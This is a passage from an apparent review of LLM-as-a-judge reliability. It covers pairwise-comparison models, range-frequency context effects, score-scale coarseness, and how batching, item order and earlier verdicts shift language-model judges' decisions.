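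If A beats C at some other rate, the strengths don't fit, and the size of the mismatch determines which models are ruled out. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) places both models in a wider family, in which the chance of winning is some increasing function of the difference in strength. In every model in the family, A beats C more than 75% of the time. An observed rate of 80% therefore contradicts Bradley–Terry, though another curve might still fit, while a rate of 70% contradicts the whole family. Below 50%, the three majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. *TrustJudge* found cycles of this kind in judges' choices. With only 100 comparisons per pair, a gap of five points between the predicted and the observed rate could easily be chance.

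A real contradiction still doesn't prove that context changed the judge's impression. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined samples B and C of equal quality, both better than A, with C much harder to judge. B and C each win half of their comparisons with each other. But B beats A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and C beats A only 70 or 80%, because people sometimes misjudge C as far worse than it is. Bradley–Terry would require B and C to beat A equally often. An answer on a subject about which the judge has little information could produce the same pattern as C.

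Passing the test doesn't prove much either. In another of Thurstone's examples, B is one and a half times as hard to judge as A, and C is one and a half times as hard to judge as B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is one and a half times as large as the gap between A and B. The full law predicts that C would beat A about 85% of the time and Case V predicts 87%, a difference too small for most experiments to detect.

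The test works best on three answers to the same question. When A, B and C are whole models, the rates are averages over many questions, and the prediction can fail even if the judge is consistent on every question. If A beats B on 75% of the questions and B beats C on 75%, A could beat C on 50% to 100%, depending on how the two sets of questions overlap.

### What comparisons leave out

Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the predictions, so Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, make the strengths sum to zero by convention. Comparisons can show that A is better than B, but they can't show whether either is good. They can't support a pass mark unless the set includes an item of known standard. Bong and Rinaldo also note that if no comparisons connect two groups of items, no amount of data can rank an item in one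 group against an item in the other. This normally applies to answers to different questions, since a judge compares only answers to the same question.

Very wide gaps also cause a problem, because if A wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. Finite estimates exist only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that an item with no wins violates this condition, and that Thurstone's model then fails too.

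*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to give every item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. With only two real items, A and B, and a fictitious opponent of average strength, A's estimated lead is 2.8 after ten straight wins over B and 4.8 after a hundred. The lead is finite, but it depends on the number of comparisons and on the fictitious games, so it is a poor measure of the real gap.

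A language model judge's most probable verdict on a pair tends to be the same each time, so an evaluator who records only that verdict can't distinguish a small, obvious improvement from a huge one. This matters when two models have different strengths. Suppose one model has slightly better style on 60 prompts and the other avoids a serious factual error on another 40. If the judge always notices both kinds of difference, the stylish model wins 60% of the comparisons even if the accurate one is better on average. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves that no algorithm that relies only on such choices can systematically find the most preferred model. To measure how strong preferences are, Whitfill collected 25,000 judgments based on people's willingness to pay.

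A split vote is also hard to interpret. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall direction of preference. A 60% win rate could come from random variation, from judges who consistently disagree with each other, or from pairs that the judges would have called a tie. Bradley–Terry treats it as a small difference in strength in every case. Asking the same judge again helps to identify consistent disagreement, and letting judges abstain reveals the ties.

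### What coarse scales lose

Absolute scores can indicate how good an answer is and how much better it is than another, but integer scores can't show small differences. In the graded-response model that *AGORA* (2026) uses, latent quality is continuous, and a judge becomes likely to give the next higher score as quality passes a threshold. Two answers whose quality falls between the same two thresholds will usually get the same score. Each judge has its own thresholds, which are low for a lenient judge, so a 4 from one judge can mean a different quality than a 4 from another.

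*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that some judges effectively use only three of the five scores on a 1–5 scale. A judge that only answers 3, 4 or 5 has two usable thresholds between scores instead of four, and its scores contain no information about where a 1 or a 2 would begin.

Noise can help a judge's scores distinguish answers of similar quality. If a judge without noise rounds its impression to the nearest integer, answers of quality 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4 however often it scores them. If the impression varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weaker answer sometimes gets a 3 and the stronger one sometimes gets a 5, and over many runs their averages are close to 3.6 and 4.4. The mean score, weighted by the probability of each score, can recover the difference in a single run, provided that those probabilities reflect the judge's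 uncertainty about quality. Using only the most probable score gives both answers a 4 again.

The mean loses information too. Liu and colleagues describe two judges that both output 4, one with its probability concentrated on 4 and the other with it spread over 3, 4 and 5. If the spread is symmetrical, both means are also 4, and only the full distributions show that one judge is less certain.

A judge's probabilities can contain useful distinctions that its most probable score discards. On the RewardBench pairs where the most probable scores tied, Wang and colleagues found that the mean identified the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Lengthening the scale from 9 to 99 points reduced ties between the most probable scores from 35% to 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. When they used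 the mean rounded to the nearest point instead, the longer scale reduced GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3%.

### The assumption each format needs

Absolute scoring needs the same mapping from quality to score for every item, though the mapping may be curved if only the order of the answers matters. Human ratings of squares violate this assumption of a fixed mapping, as the range-frequency model predicts. Grading each answer in a fresh prompt removes the other answers from the context, but a judge could still be stricter about code than about poems.

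Pairwise comparison avoids this requirement because the judge never has to name a number, and for people it also seems to reduce errors. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on seven tasks, each given to 100 people who either estimated a value for every item or compared items in pairs. People who compared circles were wrong about which was larger 6% of the time, while those who estimated each circle's area put them in the wrong order 18% of the time. For distances between cities, the figures were 17% and 46%. The advantage was much smaller for advertising taglines, where the researchers could measure only disagreement (29% against 31%).

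They conclude that people don't compare by first scoring each item. But a choice between two items gives at most one bit of information, so comparisons estimate quality better than scores only when they are sufficiently less noisy.

Pairwise comparison requires each item's strength to stay the same whatever its opponent. Hsee's study of music dictionaries suggests how this could fail, since people gave the number of entries more weight once they had a second dictionary to compare. If the features that count depend on the opponent, an item has no single strength, but a Bradley–Terry fit will still assign it one. Okahara and colleagues warn that the fitted strengths are then systematically distorted, and that even a complete and balanced set of win–loss comparisons doesn't guarantee undistorted estimates.

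More elaborate models can allow for some effects of context. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the log-odds that a judge prefers candidate A to candidate B as

log-odds = a × q + b + δ + κ + e

where q is the preference that the panel of judges shares and a is how strongly this judge responds to it. The judge's general lean towards A is b. Changing the prompt adds δ for all judges and a further κ for this one. Both terms are the same for every pair of answers, so if a change in the prompt affects some pairs more than others, the model treats the extra effect as noise. And because q is whatever the judges have in common, a bias that they all share counts as quality.

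An evaluator can use the comparisons to test whether strength is fixed, by checking predictions such as the 90% above. With scores from a single context, there is no equivalent way to check the mapping.

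## Experiments that test language models for range and frequency effects

Checking the mapping requires ratings of the same item in at least two contexts. Two experiments on language models closely resemble the studies of range and frequency effects in people. One varied whether the model could see other items, and the other varied how good those items were.

### Sums of money, alone and together

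Marks and Vollberg asked ten models to imagine a lottery in which they pick one of two shapes and, if they pick correctly, win or lose a stated sum. The models rated how the win or loss would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each of 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12 appeared both as a gain and as a loss.

All ten models rated each outcome in a separate prompt. Two of them, kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano, also rated the outcomes under two other conditions. In one, each prompt included the model's earlier trials and answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes and the model returned 40 ratings. These two models each had 30 runs in all three conditions.

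Marks and Vollberg fitted a power curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ

If the exponent ρ is 1, the curve is a straight line. If it is near 0, all amounts get almost the same rating. The last three columns below follow from their fitted curves for gains.

| Model and condition | ρ, gains | ρ, losses | Winning £0.20 | Winning £2 | Winning £12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kimi-k2.5, alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 21 | 30 |
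| kimi-k2.5, earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4 | 16 | 44 |
| kimi-k2.5, all together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1 | 9 | 50 |
| gpt-5-nano, alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| gpt-5-nano, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | 26 | 48 |
| gpt-5-nano, all together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 3 | 18 |

A second study replaced the lottery with a stock that the model turned out to own, and the sums with percentage changes in the stock's price. The exponents were 0.26–0.43 when the model rated each change alone, 0.52–0.68 when it could see its earlier ratings, and 0.98–0.99 when it rated all the changes together.

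The range half of Parducci's model can explain the straight line. A language model that rates a £2 win alone can compare it only with what it learned in training. When it is given the whole list, it can also compare the win with the largest gain and loss, which are both £12. It should then put the £12 outcomes at the two ends of the scale and space the others in proportion to their amounts, and kimi-k2.5 did almost exactly that.

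The frequency principle predicts a curve, because half of the 20 amounts are £2 or less. Winning £2 ranks 30th from the bottom among the 40 outcomes, so a model that used only ranks would rate it 24, while one that used only the range would rate it 8. The fitted curves for kimi-k2.5 give 9 for winning £2 and −11 for losing it, which corresponds to a weight w on range of roughly 0.85 to 0.95. The ratings therefore show little sign of a frequency effect. This is compatible with the human results, since people give frequency less than a fifth of the weight on a 100-point scale.

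The straight line also has simpler explanations. The amounts appear in the prompt, so a model can produce a line by multiplying each amount by about four, or by copying it. A judge that grades an essay has no such number to copy. In some runs, gpt-5-nano may have copied the amounts, because its average rating for a £12 win is only 18 points, where the range principle predicts 50. Marks and Vollberg checked for ratings that merely repeat the amount, among other problems, and flagged more than a negligible number only in this model's joint condition. Removing the flagged ratings didn't change the overall conclusions.

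The joint condition also changed the response format, and a model may spread its numbers out more when it gives 40 ratings in one list. Marks and Vollberg address this with the condition that kept earlier ratings in view, where the model still gave one rating per prompt and the curve still straightened. But it straightened only partway, so the format may account for some of the additional straightening in the joint condition.

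The bounded scale may matter too. When earlier ratings were visible, a curve that rises steadily and then levels off fitted best in 7 of kimi-k2.5's 30 runs and 9 of gpt-5-nano's. In those runs, the model may have used most of the scale before it reached the largest sums. Marks and Vollberg suggest trying scales without end points.

Finally, the range principle can't straighten a curved set of impressions, because it only stretches or shrinks them to fit the scale. So either the list changed the model's impression of each sum, or the curve in the isolated ratings came from how the model converted its impressions to numbers.

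The models' choices between gambles and sure sums favour the mapping. If kimi-k2.5 valued money as its isolated ratings suggest, with an exponent of 0.2, a 50% chance of £12 would be worth less to it than a certain £4 (0.5 × 12^0.2 = 0.82, against 4^0.2 = 1.32). Yet kimi-k2.5 and four other models took the gamble in at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value. This isn't conclusive because, as Marks and Vollberg point out, a choice always puts amounts side by side.

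Other items can also pull a response towards them. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tested models on estimating lengths, locations, distances and durations, and reports that their estimates leaned towards the centre of the range of stimuli, as human estimates do. In a set of mostly long lines, this would make a medium line's estimate longer, whereas the range-frequency model predicts a lower rating for it. Estimating a length is a different task from choosing a category on a fixed scale, but the finding suggests that judges won't necessarily show a contrast effect.

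### Relevance after good and bad passages

Judges do show contrast when the surrounding items differ enough. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models grade passages for their relevance to a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer). Each prompt contained a batch of passages that human assessors had also graded. The batch began with four or eight passages that the assessors had graded 3 in one version and 0 in the other, and it ended with four or eight target passages that they had graded 2. The experiment covered ten queries, with 20 random draws of passages for each.

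The table shows how much higher the targets scored after irrelevant passages than after excellent ones, averaged over the ten queries.

| Judge | 4 passages, then 4 targets | 4 passages, then 8 targets | 8 passages, then 8 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

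These effects are large for a scale only three points long. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave the targets an average of 0.61 after eight excellent passages and 1.84 after eight irrelevant ones. Human assessors in an earlier experiment by Scholer and colleagues also graded passages more generously after seeing irrelevant ones.

Chen and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B contradict the claim in their abstract that the effect appears regardless of the model and the combination. In the longest batches, Llama 2 70B scored the targets significantly higher after excellent passages for five queries and significantly lower for two. They suggest that an early high score may sometimes raise later ones, but they didn't test this. All four models are old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current judges.

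The experiment can't separate the effects of range and rank, because the first passages changed both. The targets are the worst items in the batch after excellent passages and the best after irrelevant ones. Range alone would move them from the bottom of the scale to the top, a shift of 3 points in every column, while rank alone would move their average score by about 1.7, 1.1 and 1.6 points in the three columns.

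For both GPT models, the shift was smallest with four passages and eight targets, as the frequency principle predicts. But the targets in that column are also further from the first passages, on average, than those in the first column, so an influence that fades with distance could explain the drop between the two columns. Every observed shift is also far smaller than either principle predicts, probably because the written definitions of the scores kept the ratings from moving further.

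A shift in relevance may be partly reasonable. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the ecological role of sea otters. A passage explaining that sea urchins can destroy kelp forests looks irrelevant by itself, but becomes relevant next to one explaining that otters eat the urchins.

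Huang and colleagues also measured how much randomly chosen companion documents affect a verdict. A model they had trained for the task judged the same relevant document 30 times, alongside documents drawn at random from the top 100 search results. Resampling the other documents accounted for about 9% of the variance in its verdicts. Changing only the order accounted for 16% in batches of two and 36% in batches of ten. They call these shares a heuristic because the sources of variance aren't independent. Random draws also tend to give batches of similar average quality, so the 9% figure doesn't contradict the large shifts after uniformly excellent or irrelevant passages.

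Some developers rely on context to spread scores out. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviews other models to pick the best ones for a team. When it graded ten candidates separately, all of them scored 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The system now shows the interviewer the transcripts side by side and has it score them again. The range principle would predict wider spacing from this change alone, but the new prompt also forbids identical scores unless the answers are "genuinely indistinguishable", so any wider spacing could come from that instruction.

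### A test that separates range from rank

The human experiments suggest a better design. Parducci and Wedell changed the ranks of squares without changing the smallest and largest squares. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) varied the distribution of exam scores in a task closer to grading, in which people rated the overall performance of hypothetical students from one or two scores.

A version for judges could use questions with a checklist of 20 facts, so that the number of facts in an answer stands for its quality. The judge grades batches of 11 answers. One of them, the target, contains five facts and has identical wording in every batch. Three sets are enough:

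- The mostly weak set has eight answers worse than the target and two better. Its worst answer contains no facts and its best contains ten.
- The mostly strong set has two worse answers and eight better ones, with the same end points.
- The wide set is the mostly weak set with its best answer replaced by one that contains all 20 facts.

If each fact adds equally to quality, the predictions for the target on a 1–9 scale are:

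| Set | Range value | Frequency value | Range alone | Rank alone | Compromise, w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly weak | 0.50 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Mostly strong | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Wide | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

The range principle predicts that ratings change only when the range widens, and the frequency principle predicts that they change only when the skew reverses. The compromise between the two principles uses the weight that Parducci and Wedell found for people using nine categories.

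To estimate w, convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the target's score in the mostly strong set from its score in the mostly weak one. The range values cancel:

J(weak) − J(strong) = (1 − w) × (0.8 − 0.2)

For example, a difference of 0.12 gives w = 0.8. This step doesn't require each fact to add the same amount to quality, which is useful because nobody knows how a judge spaces answers internally.

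However, a judge that ignored the other answers entirely would show no difference, and the formula would then give w = 1, as if the judge used only the range. A judge with a rubric probably falls somewhere between a fixed standard and a purely relative one. One way to allow for this is to add a second weight, c, for the influence of context as a whole:

J = (1 − c) × A + c × (wR + (1 − w)F)

Here A is the score the judge gives the target when grading it alone. Dividing the change in score from reversing the skew by the change in F now gives c(1 − w). Dividing the change in score from widening the range by the change in R gives cw. The sum of these two results is c, and dividing cw by c gives w.

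Suppose that reversing the skew moves the target by 0.06 and widening the range moves it by 0.10. Then c(1 − w) = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1 and cw = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. Adding these gives c = 0.5, so context has half of the total weight, and range has a weight of w = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 within that half. The second step depends on the spacing of the answers. Using several targets would help check it, because raising the top of the range should shrink all their range values by the same factor.

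The experimenter would then repeat all three sets on 3-point and 100-point scales. If judges show the same category effect as humans, reversing the skew should move the target's rating by about 27% of the scale with three categories, 12% with nine and less than 12% with 100. These figures assume that context has its full weight. A judge that follows a rubric should show smaller shifts, but they should still shrink as the number of categories grows.

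Since order matters so much, the experimenter should keep the target in the same position while shuffling the other answers between runs. The experimenter should also use the mean score, which reflects small shifts. Running the test once with answers to the same question and once with answers to different questions would also help. A strong answer to the same question can show the judge which facts the target lacks, and that changes how the judge assesses the target as well as how it uses the scale.

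Researchers have run only parts of this test on judges. Chen and colleagues varied the quality of the other items, but they used a single four-point scale, and range and rank changed together. Huang and colleagues drew the other items at random, as did Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Judged in Company*. Xie and Alanwar found that a new random batch changed 11–22% of five small models' decisions about harmful comments and student answers. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* came close to manipulating range by showing the judge reference examples (a good answer, a bad one or both) before it scored the target. But each example came with a score, which could act as an anchor.

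No published experiment appears to have given a language model judge sets of items with the same end points but opposite skew, or widened the range while keeping the ranks fixed. None appears to have compared the resulting shifts in ratings across 3-, 9- and 100-point scales either, so there is still no estimate of w for a language model judge.

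## Experiments that change which items are judged together

Even without an estimate of w, experiments can show how often a judge changes its verdict on an item when other items surround it. Xie and Alanwar call a judge separable if its verdict on an item depends only on that item, not on the other items in the prompt or the item's position among them. Anyone who grades unrelated items in one prompt and treats the verdicts as independent assumes separability. An ordinary language model is not guaranteed to be separable, because before it writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts.

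### The same items in new batches

One item was a student's answer to a question about how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grade was "correct". The model Qwen3-4B gave the same grade when it judged the answer alone and in one random batch of 25, but in two other batches it graded the answer only partly correct. In one of those two, it gave the lower grade a probability that rounded to 1.00.

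To find out how common this is, Xie and Alanwar gave five open-weight models with 4–9 billion parameters three tasks of 2,000 items each. The models rated the harm in social media comments on five levels, graded short science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and guessed the star ratings of reviews from their text. They judged every item alone and in batches of 25, using three random divisions of the items into batches. Xie and Alanwar then turned each verdict into a yes/no decision, such as whether a comment is at least insulting or an answer is fully correct.

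In judgments of harm and of short answers, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions. Some decisions change after any edit to a prompt, so the experiment also tested two trivial edits, renaming the items' labels and rewording the instruction. The edit with the larger effect changed 4.2–8.4% of decisions. Four models with 14–32 billion parameters were more consistent, but a new batch still changed 6–15% of their decisions, 4.2–9.1 percentage points more than the trivial edits did.

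Grading items in batches changed decisions more often when the judge's probability was split between two scores, but it also changed 6–21% of decisions on items that the model scored with high confidence when it graded them alone. Using smaller batches didn't help much. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those on single items, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

On star ratings, judging reviews in a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. The models could tell good reviews from bad ones almost perfectly, so few reviews were near the four-star cutoff. The exact rating changed for 16–21% of reviews, but mostly to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the cutoff.

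### Why agreement with human labels hardly moves

The five smaller models agreed with human labels almost equally well whether they judged items in batches or one at a time. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and short answers.

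A judge's accuracy can stay the same while its decisions change, because it can make the same number of errors on different items. Suppose a judge gets 250 of 1,000 decisions wrong in each of two runs, and 180 of the errors are on the same items. Then 70 items are wrong only in the first run and another 70 only in the second. Accuracy is 75% in both runs, but 140 decisions, or 14%, have changed. The judges in this experiment disagreed with the human labels on 20–38% of decisions, so far more decisions could have changed than did without affecting accuracy.

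AUROC also does not measure a general change in severity. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, while its AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.835. A moderation team that validated the batched judge by AUROC would see a slight improvement but would remove far fewer comments.

### Small shifts, many flips

Xie and Alanwar explain the size of the effect with a threshold model. Each item has an underlying score that varies somewhat with context, and the decision is "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. Let D be the share of the scores' total variance that comes from context. If the threshold lies at the median, so that half of the decisions are "yes", the flip rate between two random contexts is

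flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ 0.45 × √D

A context that contributes 1% of the variance therefore flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. The square root appears because only items near the threshold can flip, and how near they must be depends on how far context typically moves a score. That distance is a standard deviation, the square root of a variance, so a context that contributes 1% of the variance typically moves a score by a tenth of the scores' overall standard deviation.

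AUROC, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to the variance that context adds. For example, a judge might have an AUROC of 0.80, with two equally common classes and a threshold midway between them. If context adds enough noise to make up 10% of the variance within each class, the AUROC falls only to 0.79, but about 12% of decisions differ between two contexts.

In the main experiment, D was 6–24% on harm and short answers and below 1% on star ratings. The model also predicted patterns that Xie and Alanwar hadn't fitted it to. For example, 25–50% of the comments and answers received at least one dissenting decision across six batches, and the predictions were off by 0.4 points on average. The predictions were less accurate with fifteen batches, probably because context affects some items more than others, while the model assumes the same variance for all.

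### Order, position and membership

A new random batch changes the order of an item's neighbours, the item's own position and the membership of the batch, meaning which items are in it. To separate the three, Xie and Alanwar built further batches that changed only some of them. These are the results for Gemma-4 on harm:

| Change to the batch | Order of neighbours | Item's position | Membership | Decisions changed |
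| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder only the neighbours | new | same | same | 7.8% |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.1% |
| Replace the neighbours | new | same | new | 10.8% |
| New random batch | new | new | new | 13.0% |

The variance of an item's decision is half its chance of flipping, and variance can be split into parts that add up. Subtracting the second row from the last gives the part due to membership, about one point of the 13, and subtracting the third row from the last gives the part due to position, 2.2 points. The first row gives the part due to order but slightly understates it, because the row covers only five batch positions and gives too much weight to the first, which is unusually stable. After correcting for this, Xie and Alanwar attribute 69% of the flips to order, 17% to position, 8% to membership and 6% to position and membership in combination.

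Order accounted for the largest part of the context effect for every model on both tasks. In a later run with more data, membership (which items are judged together) accounted for 11–22% of the variance that context adds to the underlying scores. Order also mattered more than membership in the relevance judgments that Huang and colleagues studied.

### Voting over orderings

If order matters most, one remedy is to grade each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tested this by dividing the items into batches at random in two ways and comparing the majority verdicts. Voting over three orderings left 71–76% of the flips between the two divisions, and voting over nine left 52–60%.

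Reordering a batch can't remove the effect of membership, but this only partly explains why flips remain after voting. Averaging scores over nine independent contexts divides the variance from context by nine, but it divides the standard deviation, and so the number of flips, by only about three. A majority vote removes fewer flips than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Under the threshold model, nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips even if membership had no effect.

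Taking a majority vote over different batches also removes the effect of batch membership, but it doesn't reproduce the judge's decisions on single items. The majority over fifteen random batches differed from the single-item decision for 8.4–17.8% of items. Some of this difference came from a general change in severity, as with Gemma-4, but most of it remained when Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that both methods gave the same number of positive decisions.

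When the single-item verdict and the majority verdict across batches disagreed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the single-item verdict isn't necessarily the right one. The stronger argument for grading items alone is that two students who give the same answer should get the same mark, whoever else is in the batch.

Training can reduce the influence of order without the repeated judgements that voting requires. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score passages for relevance, with a penalty whenever a passage's score differed between two orderings. They then applied a fixed pass mark and measured the overlap between the sets of passages that passed under different orderings, defined as the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either.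 The overlap was 0.84 for the trained model and 0.44 for the untrained model. Averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orderings raised its overlap to only 0.71. Ordinary training without the penalty gave almost the same ranking quality but an overlap of 0.66, so a developer who compared only ranking quality would have missed the difference.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

A batch can influence a verdict through the texts of the other items or through the verdicts that the model has already written. Xie and Alanwar separated these two influences for 200 target items per task by stopping a model just before it wrote its verdict on the target, editing the preceding text and letting it continue.

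On harm and short answers, replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of the decisions on the targets. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%, and replacing both changed 9–22%, so the two effects overlap. Replacing only one leaves verdicts that don't match their texts. This mismatch may itself change a model's decisions, which would make each separate effect look larger than it is in normal use.

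The content of the earlier verdicts affects the model's decisions. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8–54% of decisions, but replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged the same neighbours alone changed only 2–12%. These edits alter many verdicts at once, so they don't show how much the immediately preceding one contributes.

### The case for batching

The main argument for batching is cost, since the judge reads the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. *PromptPack* (2026) describes a company that adopted batches because sending the full instructions with every advert had become too expensive.

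In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that trained coders had labelled for relevance, stance, topic and whether they framed content moderation as a problem or a solution. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while token costs fell by over 80%. The human coders had disagreed on 6–21% of the labels. Several models labelled topics more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets made the boundaries between categories clearer. Two OpenAI models lost 27–36 points in the largest batches, of up to 1,000 tweets.

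These results are compatible with those of Xie and Alanwar, because Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, with the tweets in a single random order, and so didn't measure how many labels would change in a new batch. Such changes may largely cancel out in a study that estimates what share of tweets concern a topic. But a change in severity would bias that estimate, and even changes that cancel out matter to someone whose comment is deleted as a result.

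Judging items together may also improve verdicts. *BatchEval* (2024) uses the items in a batch as references for one another and regroups them over several rounds, so that no item depends on a single set of neighbours. It reports closer agreement with human ratings, at lower cost, than grading one item at a time. In Frohmann and colleagues' experiments, putting passages in a shared prompt improved rankings when the task was to find the passages that together answer a question, but made no measurable difference for ordinary relevance. The benefit seems most plausible where items bear on each other, which isn't true of answers from different students.

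The savings are also smaller than they look, because many providers charge less for instructions that they have already processed, a feature called prompt caching. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring output and the cost of filling the cache, the input cost per item, in full-price tokens, is:

| Method | Cost per item |
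| --- | --- |
| One item per prompt, no cache | 1,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached instructions | 200 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 140 |
| Batch of 25 in nine orderings, no cache | 1,260 |

Caching the instructions saves 94% as much money as batching, and each item is still graded separately. Grading a batch in nine different orders costs more than grading every item alone at full price. Xie and Alanwar therefore recommend single-item prompts with cached instructions for ambiguous items. But Anthropic and OpenAI cache instructions only above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so a short rubric may not qualify.

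### Screening studies for a review

Batching can also change how often a judge answers yes. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide from titles and abstracts which of 6,642 studies belonged in five literature reviews. Putting 20 studies in a prompt instead of one changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

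In one review, batching raised Llama's F2 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises missed studies most, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it made 85 decisions worse and only 29 better. Batching added 101 studies, of which 29 belonged in the review. Those 29 raised the score more than the 72 mistaken additions lowered it.

Batching raised Llama's inclusion rate by 3.5–10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where 3–17% of the studies belonged, and lowered it by 25.3 points in the fifth, where 53% belonged. This tentatively supports Parducci's frequency principle, which predicts changes in these directions because a judge that tends to use "include" and "exclude" equally often will include too many studies when few belong.

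Random errors would also raise a low inclusion rate, because there are more exclusions than inclusions to reverse. They can't explain the fifth review, where about 78 of the 80 changed decisions went from "include" to "exclude". But that is one review, and GPT-5-mini's inclusion rate hardly changed in three of the other four. Hida and colleagues also used only one arrangement of the batches, and they treat the pattern as an observation, not as evidence of a mechanism.

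### Range or rank

The random batches can't show whether judges follow range or rank, because a flip rate measures how often judgments change, but not in which direction. They do limit how much the range-frequency model can explain, since it doesn't include the order of items. It could explain little more than the effect of which items are in the batch, which is the smaller part of the variance from context.

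That effect may be small only because random batches tend to be similar to one another in quality. The shifts were large when Chen and colleagues put uniformly excellent or irrelevant passages first. Comparing each verdict in the random batches with the human labels of the neighbouring items would at least show whether better neighbours raise or lower a score.

One result from the larger models does fit the range and frequency principles. They gave 36–52% of comments the same harm level when rating them one at a time, but only 21–39% when rating them in batches. Either principle would spread the ratings out this way, but so would a simple tendency to vary the numbers in a list.

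Most of these judges are small, and none is among the strongest current models, though Frohmann and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model. Its sets of passages overlapped by 0.71 when the order changed, and the pair of responses it would have supplied as preferred and rejected training examples changed between two orderings 49% of the time. Greater size seems to reduce the effect of trivial edits more than the effect of batching. Among the Qwen3 models, renaming the items' labels changed 24% of single-item decisions on harm at 1.7 billion parameters and 1% at 8 billion, while batching changed 24% and 13%. At 32 billion parameters, on a different sample of comments, batching still changed 17%.

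## Experiments on whether one verdict shifts the next, and what this does to averages

Xie and Alanwar found that editing the earlier verdicts in a batch changed later decisions, but they edited many verdicts at once. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) measured how much a single verdict shifts the next one, and in which direction. They asked three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to accept or reject the same 30 research proposals one after another, with all 30 in one prompt. They ran this 200 times per judge, in a new random order each time, which gave 6,000 verdicts per judge.

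Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The gap is 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Part of the gap would appear even if no verdict affected any other. Each proposal appears once per batch, so one that the judge has just accepted can't come up again, and the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. Suppose a judge always accepts 21 of the 30 proposals and always rejects the other nine. After an acceptance, the chance that the next verdict is also an acceptance is 20/29, or 69.0%. After a rejection, it is 21/29, or 72.4%. The gap is 1/29, or 3.4 points.

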